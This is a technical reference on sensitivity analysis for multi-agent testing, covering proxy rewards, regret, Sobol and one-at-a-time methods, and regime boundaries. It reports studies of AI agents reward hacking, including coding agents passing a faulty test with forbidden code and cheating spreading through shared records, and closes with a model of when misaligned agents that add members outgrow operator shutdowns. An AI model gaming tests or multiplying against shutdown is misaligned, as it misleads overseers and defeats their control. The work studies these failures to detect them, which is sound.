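# Sensitivity analysis over population size, composition and environment in multi-agent testing

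## Proxy reward, intended outcome and the three things a sweep varies

An agent-based simulation is a computer model of many decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared setting. The modeller gives each agent a rule of behaviour, describes the setting, runs the model step by step and records what the population does. Outcomes such as traffic jams or price wars arise from the agents' effects on one another and are not programmed directly. An agent may be a few lines of code, a program trained by reinforcement learning (which adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward), or a large language model that takes a description of the situation and outputs an action.

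Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, simulated a highway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a reinforcement-learning program controlled the rest. They wanted short commutes with little acceleration, but in one version they rewarded the program for high average speed instead. Small versions of the program learned to merge from the ramp, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger versions stopped their own cars on the ramp permanently. Average speed rose because the cars on the main road greatly outnumbered those on the ramp and no longer had to brake for merging traffic. The average commute also got longer, because the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations.

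Average speed is the proxy reward here, the measurable quantity that the agents learn to increase. The commute is the intended outcome, the result the designers want and have to measure separately. Divergence occurs when a policy (an agent's rule for choosing actions) or a run does better on the proxy reward but the same or worse on the intended outcome. A designer who looked only at average speed would have picked the larger program.

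### Population size, composition and environment

Whether a proxy reward works can depend on the other cars on the road and on the road itself. A configuration sets a value for each of three kinds of factor. Population size, N, is the number of agents that interact in a run, which here is the total number of cars. Composition is the mix of agent types. On a second road, Pan and colleagues ran one to four learning cars among ten to twenty that drove like humans. An environment parameter is a setting of the world outside the agents, such as the number of lanes, which fell from four to two to one on that second road.

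A sweep is a set of runs over chosen values of one or more of these factors, and its range is the span from the lowest value to the highest. A regime is a region of configurations in which the population behaves in one qualitative way. For example, traffic flows freely in one regime and jams in another once there are enough cars. The configurations where one regime gives way to another form the regime boundary. The sensitivity analyses covered here look for boundaries where the proxy stops tracking the outcome.

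The effect of one kind of factor is easily mistaken for that of another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave language-model agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code the instructions forbade could pass it. Passing the visible tests was the proxy, and correct code written within the rules was the intended outcome. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before any of them had seen a teammate's work. Only the teams had been told that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and this instruction, rather than population size, caused the difference. When Vaid gave the same instruction to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated; when he removed it for agents in teams, 4 of 68 did. In a further experiment, with the shared record still empty, 0 of 155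 agents cheated in teams of 7, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256.

Composition mattered much more. Adding one accepted cheat to the record, to stand in for one teammate of a different type, raised cheating from 44% to 96% for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for its gpt-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so the effect of adding a cheater depends on which model the other agents use. When Vaid planted one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but no agents cheated on a second. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) adds a case where the agent that differed from the rest had learned to cheat in training. Such agents, even when built on small open-weight models, induced the same behaviour in stronger agents through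 shared code and memory.

### Two measures of tracking

A claim that a proxy "tracks" an outcome needs a number measured in a single configuration. The tester fixes N, the composition and the environment, then records the proxy reward and the intended outcome for each policy in a set. Two measures summarise the results. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru et al., 2020) defined both for a similar problem, in which an engineer must choose among trained policies by estimated value before running any of them.

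Spearman's rank correlation, the simpler measure, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the policies' ranks by proxy reward and their ranks by intended outcome. It is +1 when the two orders agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Regret measures the outcome lost by trusting the proxy. Pick the policy with the highest proxy reward, then subtract its outcome from the best outcome in the set:

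regret = (best outcome among all policies) − (outcome of the policy with the highest proxy reward).

Paine and colleagues generalised this to regret@k, in which the engineer may try the top k policies and keep the best of them.

Rank correlation and regret can disagree badly. Suppose ten policies have the same order on both scales, except that the one with the highest proxy reward has the worst outcome. The rank correlation is still +0.45, but the regret is as large as it can be. Paine and colleagues found a similar failure on simulated humanoid tasks, where one algorithm's own value estimates made its policies look like the best of the set when they were the worst. Training pushes agents towards the top of the proxy scale, so an error there matters more than an error in the middle. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports rank correlation beside regret because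 it is still useful to a designer who will shortlist several policies and test them further.

Raw regret is hard to compare across configurations, since losing ten minutes on an empty road is a worse failure than losing ten minutes in a jam. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides regret by the gap between the best and worst outcomes in the set, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. This division becomes unstable in configurations where all policies do about equally well, but the choice of policy hardly matters there.

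One can also correlate proxy and outcome across repeated runs of a single policy, but this does not show how the two respond to a change of policy. Pan and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation over 30 runs of one trained policy at a time. It was positive in most of their settings, including some where larger models had lowered the outcome. Chance variation between runs moved proxy and outcome together even where a change of policy moved them apart. A third option is to track both during training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), which concerns models trained for legal reasoning, a proxy based on surface features of the answers rose from −0.5 to +1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls. The true reward, for correctness, stayed flat near zero, as did the rolling correlation between the two. This also counts as divergence, because the proxy improved and the outcome did not.

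### Seven agents and one resource

Both measures describe a single configuration, and averaging them over the whole sweep can lose information, as a small example shows. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), N=7 small language models compete for a resource with room for C of them. In each round, every agent either attempts access or holds back, without knowing C or N. A is the number of agents that attempt access. If A is at most C, those agents score +1 and the rest score −1. If A exceeds C, the resource overloads, and the agents that attempted access score −1 while the rest score +1.

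Here the proxy reward is the population's mean score, and the intended outcome is avoiding overload. Johnson reports overload and individual win rates, but the calculations below are this reference's own. If demand A does not cause overload, A agents score +1 and the other 7−A score −1, so the mean is (2A−7)/7. If it does, the mean is (7−2A)/7. The table gives the demand with the highest mean score for each capacity. Its last column gives the rank correlation between mean score and outcome (1 if demand stays within capacity, 0 otherwise) across the eight possible demands, from 0 to 7, each treated as a policy.

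| Capacity C | Demand with the highest mean score | Mean score | Overload? | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +3/7 | Yes | −0.51 |
| 2 | 3 | +1/7 | Yes | −0.34 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 (tie) | −1/7 | Only at 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | +1/7 | No | +0.34 |
| 5 | 5 | +3/7 | No | +0.51 |
| 6 | 6 | +5/7 | No | +0.50 |

The proxy reward is highest when demand exceeds capacity if there is room for only one or two agents, but when demand exactly equals capacity if there is room for four or more. The same proxy is therefore misleading below half capacity and works above it.

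Overshooting the resource can raise the mean score, because the score counts winners minus losers regardless of which side won. Filling the resource exactly produces C winners. Overshooting by one produces N−C−1 winners, the agents who held back, which is more than C whenever C is below (N−1)/2. For seven agents, that threshold is 3. At C=1, filling the resource exactly gives one winner and six losers, but if two agents collide at the resource, the other five win.

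Averaging the last column over C=1 to 5 gives exactly zero. The score is quite informative about overload in both regimes, but with opposite signs, so a designer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that it is uninformative. Averaging over C=3 to 6 gives +0.34, which would falsely reassure a designer whose deployment has one charging point. The average depends on the range as much as on the agents, so a sweep has to report tracking for each configuration, or at least for each regime.

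The formula also shows why the factors cannot always be studied separately. With capacity fixed at 8, the best-scoring demand still fills the resource exactly when the population rises from 9 to 15. With capacity fixed at 4, the same change turns a tie into a divergence, since four winners now compete with ten. The effect of one factor depends on the value of another, which is called an interaction effect. One-factor-at-a-time variation holds the other factors at a baseline, so whether population size appeared to matter would depend on the baseline chosen. Sobol indices, which apportion the variance of a model's output among the factors and their interactions, exist partly for this reason.

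Avoiding overload is an incomplete goal, because a population in which nobody ever tries the resource achieves it perfectly. If the designers instead count the agents served, with none served in an overload, the best-scoring demand still fails completely at C=1 and C=2, but the rank correlations become −0.17 and +0.03, and they rise to +1 at C=6. At C=2 the correlation is negligible and the regret is total, so both are worth computing. The example's arithmetic identifies the demand that scores best, which learning agents may not reach. Each of Johnson's agents adapts to its own score and none controls A, though his experiments also find a crossover near half capacity.

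### Reward misspecification as agents grow more capable

Researchers studied which conditions make proxies fail by varying a learner's capability before anyone applied the question to populations. Pan and colleagues built nine misspecified rewards in four environments: traffic, a simulated epidemic, blood-glucose control and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some measured a different quantity (speed instead of commute time), and some measured the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion into side streets. They mainly varied model size, over two to four orders of magnitude in parameter count, and also varied training time, action precision and observation quality as checks.

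The intended outcome fell as model size grew for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a threshold where the policy's behavior became qualitatively different. The stopped cars on the ramp are one example. In the epidemic, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and larger models imposed them early, when the public could see few signs of infection. Pan and colleagues called these jumps phase transitions and concluded that extrapolating a visible trend will not predict them. A sweep can also miss these thresholds if its points are too far apart.

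They did not vary the number or mix of cars, although their explanation of the highway result depends on it. Blocking the ramp raises the proxy reward because the main road holds many more cars than the ramp. With fewer cars on the main road, the gain should be smaller, and a sweep over composition would show where it disappears.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. Almost every proxy is hackable by this strict definition. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward over the situations that some ordinary base policy encounters. They define hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. They reused three of Pan and colleagues' environments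 (in the glucose one they swapped the roles, with cost in the proxy and health as the goal). Every proxy correlated with its goal under the base policy, and every correlation broke down under optimisation. In the traffic environment, optimising the proxy lowered the true reward from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. Adding a penalty for entering situations that the base policy seldom encounters brought it to −1,150, better than the base policy itself. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained against the worst of all rewards that have a given correlation with the proxy, and obtained better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. If a sweep shows that a proxy tracks the true reward under untrained or ordinary behaviour, that is therefore weak evidence that it will do so for agents that have optimised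 the proxy.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) introduced systematic variation of the environment. Their proxies mixed the true reward with a random one. They trained single agents under increasing optimisation pressure in grid worlds with sides of 2 to 14 cells, random environments of 2 to 512 states and several other families of environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. The loss of true reward between its peak and the end of optimisation was smaller for agents that gave little weight to the future. The 19.3% is an average over the environments tested, and a different set would have produced a different figure.

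It is now less clear than it looked in 2022 whether more capable models generally show a wider gap between proxy reward and intended outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, holds that the risk scales directly with capability, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment language models begin to exploit the evaluator above a certain scale. In *SpecBench*, by contrast, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found smaller gaps in stronger models. They gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, and measured the gap between scores on visible tests, the proxy, and on hidden tests that combine the same features, the outcome. Every model nearly saturated the visible tests. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in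 the amount of code, though with wide scatter.

The results probably disagree partly because the gap measures both incompetence and exploitation. A weak model that cannot make its features work together will pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without exploiting anything, so some of the SpecBench trend reflects differences in competence. Pan and colleagues' larger policies were good at the task they had and found a better way to score. Greater capability can therefore shrink the gap caused by incompetence while widening the gap caused by exploitation, and both effects may appear in a sweep that changes the models in a population.

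## Sensitivity methods compared on agent-based models

A sweep yields a measure of tracking, such as regret, for each configuration. Sensitivity analysis attributes the variation in that measure to the factors. For most agent-based models, as *Sensitivity analysis* (2016) notes, no closed-form expression links the inputs to the outputs, so modellers have to run the model at chosen configurations and infer the rest.

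Four common methods are one-factor-at-a-time variation (OFAT), Morris screening, regression and Sobol decomposition. Below, y is the output and x₁ to xₖ are the k factors. The output could be the regret in a configuration, or 1 if proxy and outcome diverge there and 0 otherwise.

### What the four methods compute

In one-factor-at-a-time (OFAT) analysis, the analyst varies one factor over several values, plots the model output y, and returns the factor to its baseline before varying the next. The older version changes the factor by one small step, or sets it to its two extremes, and reports the change in y. Extended OFAT uses about ten values across a wide range, which makes a sudden jump in the curve visible.

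Morris screening repeats such steps from many starting points. From a random configuration x, the analyst raises factor i by an amount Δ and computes its elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [y(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, xₖ) − y(x)] / Δ

The mean absolute value of EEᵢ over r starting points measures how much the factor matters. The standard deviation of EEᵢ measures how much the effect varies between those points, either because the response is curved or the factor interacts with others. The usual design needs r(k+1) configurations for k factors. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, count Morris screening as a global method because it samples effects at many locations, not only around one baseline.

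Regression starts from configurations drawn at random, with all factors varying at once. The analyst fits

y ≈ b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

by least squares and multiplies each bᵢ by the standard deviation of xᵢ over that of y, which makes the coefficients comparable. R², the share of the output's variance that the fitted line explains, shows how far to trust the ranking. If R² is 0.4, the coefficients describe less than half of what the model does.

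Sobol decomposition needs no fitted line. The first-order index of a factor is

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

To read it from the inside out: fix xᵢ at some value, average y over all the other factors, then see how much this average varies as xᵢ moves through its range. The total index is

Tᵢ = E[V(y | x₋ᵢ)] / V(y)

where x₋ᵢ stands for every factor except xᵢ. It measures the variance that remains, on average, once all the other factors are known. Tᵢ is at least as large as Sᵢ, and the difference between them is the part of the factor's influence that comes from interactions.

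To estimate both indices, the analyst draws two tables, A and B, of n random configurations each. For each of the k factors, she copies A and replaces that factor's column with the one from B. This gives n(k+2) configurations to run. Magliocca, McConnell and Walls (2018), in *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities*, cite an analysis of five uncertain inputs that took 7,168 model runs, which matches the formula for n=1,024.

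Sobol decomposition needs far more runs than the other methods. Suppose a tester has six factors: population size, the share of a second agent type, and four environment parameters. With n=512, Sobol decomposition takes 512 × 8 = 4,096 configurations. Running each one with 20 random seeds makes 81,920 runs, which would take 57 days on one machine at a minute per run.

| Method, with six factors | Configurations | Runs with 20 seeds |
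|---|---|---|
| OFAT, 11 values per factor | 66 | 1,320 |
| Morris screening, 20 starting points | 140 | 2,800 |
| Regression, 1,000 random configurations | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sobol decomposition, n=512 | 4,096 | 81,920 |

These figures assume that one run yields one value of y. Calculating regret requires comparing a set of policies, so a tester with ten policies must run all ten in each configuration, which raises the number of runs for the Sobol method to 819,200.

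The decomposition assumes that factors vary independently, but the shares of three or more agent types cannot, because they must add up to one. The simplest remedy is to treat the whole composition as a single factor. Saltelli and colleagues list the ability to group factors this way among the properties of a good sensitivity method.

### One harvesting model, three analyses

In 2016 a group of modellers compared extended OFAT, regression and Sobol decomposition on the same small agent-based model. Its agents live on a square grid where a resource grows and diffuses between cells. At each step an agent looks at the resource and the crowding around it and decides whether to harvest, move or rest. Agents use energy to harvest, move and stay alive. Those with plenty of energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit their tendencies to harvest and to move, with small random changes. Agents that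 run out of energy die.

The group varied 15 factors, including the resource's growth rate (0 to 0.5), its diffusion rate (0 to 0.25) and the initial number of agents. They varied the initial number from 0 to 1,000 for OFAT, but only from 0 to 400 for the global methods because almost 90% of runs over the wider range ended in extinction. The output was the number of living agents, averaged over steps 500 to 1,000. The group did not measure a proxy reward, so the study is evidence about how to find regime boundaries but not about divergence itself.

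OFAT took 1,650 runs, with 11 values per factor and ten seeds per value. For 11 of the 15 factors, the curve had a tipping point at which the population dropped to zero. Diffusion had two of these. Without diffusion, exhausted cells never recovered and the agents starved. As diffusion got faster, the number of agents fluctuated more widely. It reached zero in some runs at rates between 0.10 and 0.15, and the population always died out at rates of 0.175 and above. A larger carrying capacity (the most resource a cell can hold) supported more agents but also destabilised the population, and the population could die out if harvesting used very little energy. The modellers worked out these mechanisms by looking at individual runs near the tipping points.

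The regression used 1,000 random configurations with five seeds each. A straight-line fit explained less than half of the variance, and a fit with 606 coefficients, including three-way interactions, still explained only 70%. The fits were poor because many runs ended at zero and a few ended with very large populations. The 14 largest of the 1,000 outputs accounted for a quarter of the variance, and the 61 largest accounted for half.

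The group computed the Sobol indices from 17,000 configurations (n=1,000), each run once. The first-order indices added up to 0.46, so more than half of the variance came from interactions, which OFAT cannot detect. The estimates were poor, because the confidence intervals were wide and some included negative values, which are impossible for a share of variance. Carrying capacity and the largest permitted harvest still stood out. The energy cost of harvesting also ranked high, but its index could not show whether this cost drove populations extinct, changed the size of those that survived, or produced a few extreme values. The OFAT curves had already shown that it did the first two.

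The group therefore recommended starting with extended OFAT for an agent-based model. To study interactions, they would add a global method if the output is close to normally distributed, the regression fits well and the confidence intervals stay positive. A tracking measure that jumps at a regime boundary will often fail the normality condition. The recommendation is based on one model and on a baseline at which the population usually survived. If the agents had already died out at the baseline, many of the curves would probably have been flat at zero.

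### The case for moving factors together

Saltelli and colleagues regard one-at-a-time analysis as perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear. Their main argument, presented as a proof in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, is geometric. If the range of each factor is scaled to the side of a cube with the baseline at the centre, one-at-a-time points lie on the lines from the centre to the middle of each face, so they all fit inside the sphere that touches the faces. This sphere fills about half of the cube with three factors, 8% with six and only 0.25% with ten. One-at-a-time analysis never samples the corners, where several factors are high or low together, so it would miss a divergence that needs many agents, an unusual mix and a scarce resource all at once.

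Saltelli and colleagues also explain why modellers still vary one factor at a time. Any change in the output must be due to the factor that moved. Modellers also trust their baseline and are reluctant to go far from it, and a model is more likely to crash when many inputs change together. Saltelli and colleagues count these crashes as a benefit of global analysis, because it seldom ends without exposing an error in the code. They add that reflecting the full uncertainty in the inputs may produce an embarrassingly wide range of outputs.

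The harvesting study is consistent with the geometric argument. Its 17,000 Sobol configurations did reach the corners of the parameter space, but averaging the results of configurations where the agents survived with those where they died hid the extinctions.

Ligmann-Zielinska, Siebers and colleagues (2020) argue in *One Size Does Not Fit All* that the choice of method depends on the model's purpose. An abstract model, built to explore an idea with only the most essential data, may need only a simple method. Applied models, which inform policy, contain more detail and data, and a more sophisticated analysis may be critical before users receive the results. Their roadmap nevertheless favours routine use of global methods, on the ground that only these capture interactions. It also lists newer techniques that use an output's whole distribution instead of its variance, or that look directly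 for regime shifts and tipping points. By the paper's standard, a model used to test whether a population of agents is safe to deploy is an applied model, and OFAT alone is not enough.

### A failure with two thresholds

A constructed example shows what each camp gets right. Suppose that proxy and outcome diverge when more than 50 agents interact and a second agent type's share of them exceeds 0.3. Let the number of agents N be uniform between 0 and 100, the second type's share be uniform between 0 and 1, and y be 1 for divergence and 0 otherwise.

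50% of the values of N and 70% of the shares lie above their thresholds, so y equals 1 for a fraction 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of configurations. Its variance is therefore 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275.

The average of y is 0.7 when N is above 50 and 0 when it is below. The variance of this average is 0.7² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1225, so the first-order index of N is 0.1225 / 0.2275, or about 0.54. The average of y is 0.5 when the share is above the threshold and 0 when it is below, which gives a variance of 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.0525 and an index of about 0.23. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.23, so the total indices are 0.77 for N and 0.46 for the share.

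These numbers depend on the range of N, even though the agents behave in the same way throughout.

| Range of N | First-order index of N | First-order index of the share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 60 to 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 to 40 | undefined | undefined | undefined |

Between 60 and 100 agents, N is always above its threshold, so the outcome depends only on the share. Between 0 and 40, divergence never occurs, so the variance is zero and the formulas divide by zero. A tester could mistake the 0 to 40 sweep for a clean result, and a ranking from either of the other two sweeps would mislead someone working in a different range. Later sections discuss published rankings that changed with their ranges.

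Even with the right range, a variance index can rank the factors but does not locate a regime boundary. If divergence instead occurred when N is below 50 and the share is below 0.7, the failure would move to the opposite corner, into small populations with a lower share of the second type. All three indices would stay the same, because half of the values of N and 0.7 of the shares would still meet the condition.

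Whether OFAT can locate the boundary depends on the baseline. From N=75 and a share of 0.5, inside the failing region, lowering N reveals the threshold at 50 and lowering the share reveals the one at 0.3. From N=25 and a share of 0.15, both curves stay at zero. A baseline chosen at random has a 35% chance of finding both thresholds, a 35% chance of finding only the one for N, a 15% chance of finding only the one for the share, and a 15% chance of finding neither. The obvious baseline, the midpoint of both ranges, is at N=50, just short of the threshold, and from there the share seems to have no effect.

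### Classifying configurations by regime

One way to avoid this problem is to use the regime itself as the output. The group that ran the harvesting comparison later did this with surrogate models, which are fast statistical models trained to imitate a slow simulation. They sampled configurations across all the ranges, ran the simulation and labelled each run by whether the population had survived. They then used a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two sets of points, to predict the regime of configurations they had not run.

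For each factor they computed the range of the conditional probability of a regime:

Rᵢ = max P(regime | xᵢ) − min P(regime | xᵢ)

where the maximum and the minimum are over the values of xᵢ. In the two-threshold example, this is 0.7 for N and 0.5 for the share. With N limited to 0–40 it is 0 for both, where the Sobol indices are undefined. Better still, the tester keeps the classifier and can plot its boundary for any pair of factors. A second surrogate then predicts y within one regime, which separates the factors that push a population over the boundary from those that matter once it is on one side.

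The group tried this on three models and measured no proxy reward in any of them. In a set of predator–prey equations, 1,000 training points were enough for the classifier to reach an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 means no errors. The prey's survival threshold (the density below which its numbers decline) had the most influence on whether the populations survived, with a sensitivity index of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the predators' mortality. Among surviving populations, mortality had more influence than the threshold on the number of predators.

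The classifier was less accurate on the harvesting model, with an F1 score of 0.87 from 1,500 training points. The energy used in harvesting (0.47), the efficiency of converting food into energy (0.42) and the largest permitted harvest (0.42) had the most influence on extinction. The growth rate of the resource hardly affected survival but had the largest effect on the size of surviving populations. A larger permitted harvest raised the chance of survival but reduced the number of survivors. A single index for the whole space would have combined these opposite effects.

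The third model, of a Philippine tuna fishery, comes closest to testing a proxy. Its companies buy and sell vessels, its vessels decide each day where to fish, and the modellers recorded both company profit and the remaining fish stock. If profit were the proxy reward and the stock the intended outcome, one could look for the point where higher profit no longer accompanies a healthy stock. The group analysed the two outputs separately and did not compare them. Factors governing the entry of new companies were among those that most affected whether the fishery survived for 50 years, but they had little effect on stock or profit in the fisheries that did survive. The price of fish strongly affected profit but had little effect on survival.

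The method needs the regimes defined in advance. This is easy for divergence, where a configuration fails if its regret exceeds a stated limit. The method also needs enough examples of each regime. If only three configurations in 10,000 fail, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the classifier will learn to predict that no configuration fails. Sampling more densely where the surrogate's predictions are poor helps only after the first failure has been found.

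### Measuring how much the ranking changes

A tester who already has a Sobol analysis may want to know whether its single ranking is hiding different regimes. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, proposed a number for this, the heterogeneity index H. The analyst divides the configurations into regions, by the value of the output, by the value of one factor, or by a condition such as "the resource collapsed". Within each region she computes how much each factor matters, splitting every two-way interaction equally between its two factors, and rescales the results to add up to one. If Pᵢᵣ is the resulting weight of factor i in region r, the difference between regions r and s is

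Dᵣₛ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢᵣ − Pᵢₛ|

and H is the average of D over all pairs of regions. It is 0 if the factors have the same relative weights everywhere and 1 if the regions have no influential factor in common.

One of their test models, simple enough to check by hand, has the output A + (1 + 4K)B, where A and B are uniform between 0 and 1 and K is a switch that is equally often 0 and 1. With the switch off, A and B each account for half of the variance. With it on, B is multiplied by five and contributes 25 times as much variance as A, so their shares are 1/26 and 25/26. A's share of the variance differs between the two regions by 1/2 − 1/26 = 6/13, so H is about 0.46. Such a switch could represent a change in composition that makes a different environment parameter decisive.

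Kozlova and colleagues tested the index on nine such functions and then on three engineering and environmental models. None of the three models is agent-based or has a proxy reward.

| Model | Output | Regions | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden pallets | Carbon footprint | Five equal parts of the output | 0.54 |
| River flood | Water depth | Five equal parts of the output | 0.19 |
| River flood | Water depth | Flood or no flood | 0.64 |
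| River flood | Overflow | Five equal parts of the output | 0.23 |
| River flood | Overflow | Flood or no flood | 0.68 |
| River flood | Cost | Five equal parts of the output | 0.20 |
| River flood | Cost | Flood or no flood | 0.37 |
| Welded steel | Effective stress | Five equal parts of the output | 0.38 |

The flood model is the most useful of these for a tester who is worried about rare failures. Floods made up about 0.03% of the runs. When Kozlova and colleagues cut the output into five equal parts, the floods disappeared into the top fifth and H was low. When they split the runs into floods and non-floods instead, H roughly tripled for water depth and overflow. River flow explained nearly all the variation in water depth in runs without a flood, while riverbed roughness explained most of it during a flood. Dyke height was the main source of variation in overflow overall, but it mattered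 much less once the water was over the top. However, they could make this better split only because they knew what a flood was and could run the model three million times to collect about a thousand floods.

In the steel model, steel grade had a modest global importance of 0.10, but dividing the runs by grade gave an H of 0.24, so the other factors' weights changed considerably between grades. A tester who dropped the factors with the lowest Sobol indices might drop one that determines the population's regime.

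H does not detect when an effect changes direction. In the pallet model, using each pallet more often lowers emissions if old pallets go to landfill and raises them if they are burned, because the emissions accounting credits burning wood with replacing fossil fuel. The index for disposal method was only 0.03, since variance depends on the size of an effect but not its sign. If adding agents improved tracking in one environment and worsened it equally in another, the index for that environment parameter could also be close to zero. The method also requires y to vary within every region, so it cannot be used as it stands on the two-threshold example, where y is constant whenever N is below 50. A continuous measure such as regret might make it workable.

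The method also needs many samples. Kozlova and colleagues suggest starting with five regions and about 10,000 sampled configurations, and they found that estimates from 100 configurations were clearly unreliable.

### Seeds, skew and two-peaked outputs

Agent-based models give different results under different random seeds, and this noise distorts the sensitivity indices. Let σ² be the variance between seeds within a configuration, and suppose the tester averages y over m seeds. The variance of the averages is then the variance due to the factors plus σ²/m. If seeds and factors contribute equally to the variance and m is 1, every first-order index comes out at half its true value. Total indices come out too high, and a factor with no effect would get 0.5 because each rerun changes y. With 20 seeds, the first-order indices are about 5% too low and the total index of a factor with no effect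 is about 0.05.

A small pilot run will show how serious this is. In the harvesting model, the variance between seeds was 0.88% of the total, so running each Sobol configuration once did little harm. Magliocca and colleagues modeled housing development on a coast threatened by storms, and fixed the random seed for everything outside their seven experimental factors. This removes the noise but ties the results to one draw of the agents' incomes and tastes. They did not measure a proxy reward.

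A low average can also hide a few very noisy configurations, which tend to lie near a regime boundary. At a diffusion rate of 0.15, some runs of the harvesting model ended with no agents and others with around 100. The mean describes none of these runs, so a tester should report the fraction of seeds that ended in each regime. The same applies to a configuration where the proxy works under most seeds but fails badly under the rest.

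Variance is a poor summary of outputs like these, and Magliocca and colleagues recommend combining it with a method that compares whole distributions. They used an index called PAWN. The analyst plots the cumulative distribution of y with all factors free, plots it again with one factor fixed, and takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves. She repeats this for several fixed values and summarises the gaps. The result depends on the summary she chooses. In the two-threshold example, the largest gap is 0.35 for both factors, while the median gap is 0.35 for N and 0.15 for the share. She can also apply the method to one part of the distribution, such as its worst tail. Magliocca and colleagues also found that some factors gained and lost influence in cycles during a run, so an analysis of the final state alone can miss a period in which proxy and outcome diverged.

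The literature offers a procedure for choosing the number of runs per configuration rather than a fixed number. The modeller adds seeds until the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) stops changing. This took a few hundred runs at the baseline of the harvesting model, but the same group then used only ten seeds per configuration for OFAT, five for regression and one for Sobol. The procedure works better for a count of agents than for a measure of tracking such as a rank correlation, because a rank correlation may average close to zero, and dividing by that average gives a meaningless figure.

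For rare failures, the tester can choose the number of seeds based on the probability of missing the failure. If proxy and outcome diverge in a tenth of the runs of some configuration, the tester will miss the divergence 35% of the time with 10 seeds, 12% with 20 and 4% with 30.

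## Mathematical models of population thresholds

For some simple populations, a tester can predict mathematically where a regime boundary lies before running a simulation, and so choose a range that contains it. The four models here concern the number of agents, the environment relative to that number, the mix of agents, and the balance between chance and bias. Each relies on assumptions that may not hold in a real population. Worked figures without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

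### Population size: a group that can add to itself

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when a population of misaligned AI agents that tries to add members will grow and when it will die out, which is the outcome the designers want. The model has no proxy reward.

In each interval of length τ, the population loses a fraction μ of its N members, for instance because operators shut them down. The members also make one joint attempt to add to their number. It succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new members for each existing one. The expected population follows

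τ dN/dt = N [κ p(N) − μ]

and grows only when p(N) is above the break-even probability μ/κ. If 10% of members disappear in each interval and a success adds half as many again, break-even is 0.1/0.5 = 0.20.

If every member worked alone with a fixed chance of success, more agents would raise gains and losses in the same proportion, and no size would be critical. The threshold exists because collaboration makes p rise with N. To get a formula for p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching options. They assume that pooled work is proportional to N, that the depth of the search grows with the logarithm of the work, and that each further step in depth removes the same fraction of the remaining failures. This gives

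p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) (N/N_ref)^(−β)

where p_ref is the success rate at a tested size N_ref. The exponent β is the collaboration gain: doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to break-even gives the critical size

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds a success rate of 0.10, below the break-even rate of 0.20. The population shrinks at every size tested. With a collaboration gain of 0.035, however, the critical size is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463, so a group of 500 of the same agents would grow.

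The figure of 463 is sensitive to the gain because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is about 29 here. A gain of 0.05 would give a critical size of about 169, and a gain of 0.025 about 1,780. Measuring the gain from neighbouring sizes requires many runs. The formula predicts success rates of 7.8% with 8 agents and 10% with 16, and distinguishing these rates takes roughly 2,600 runs at each size (5% two-sided significance, 80% power).

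Comparing 16 agents with one takes far fewer runs, since by the formula a single agent would succeed only 0.8% of the time. But even a clear difference gives only an imprecise extrapolation. After 600 runs with 16 agents, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 7.6% to 12.4%. Even if the tester knew the single-agent rate exactly, the estimated critical size would be about 4,500 at the low end of that interval and about 120 at the high end.

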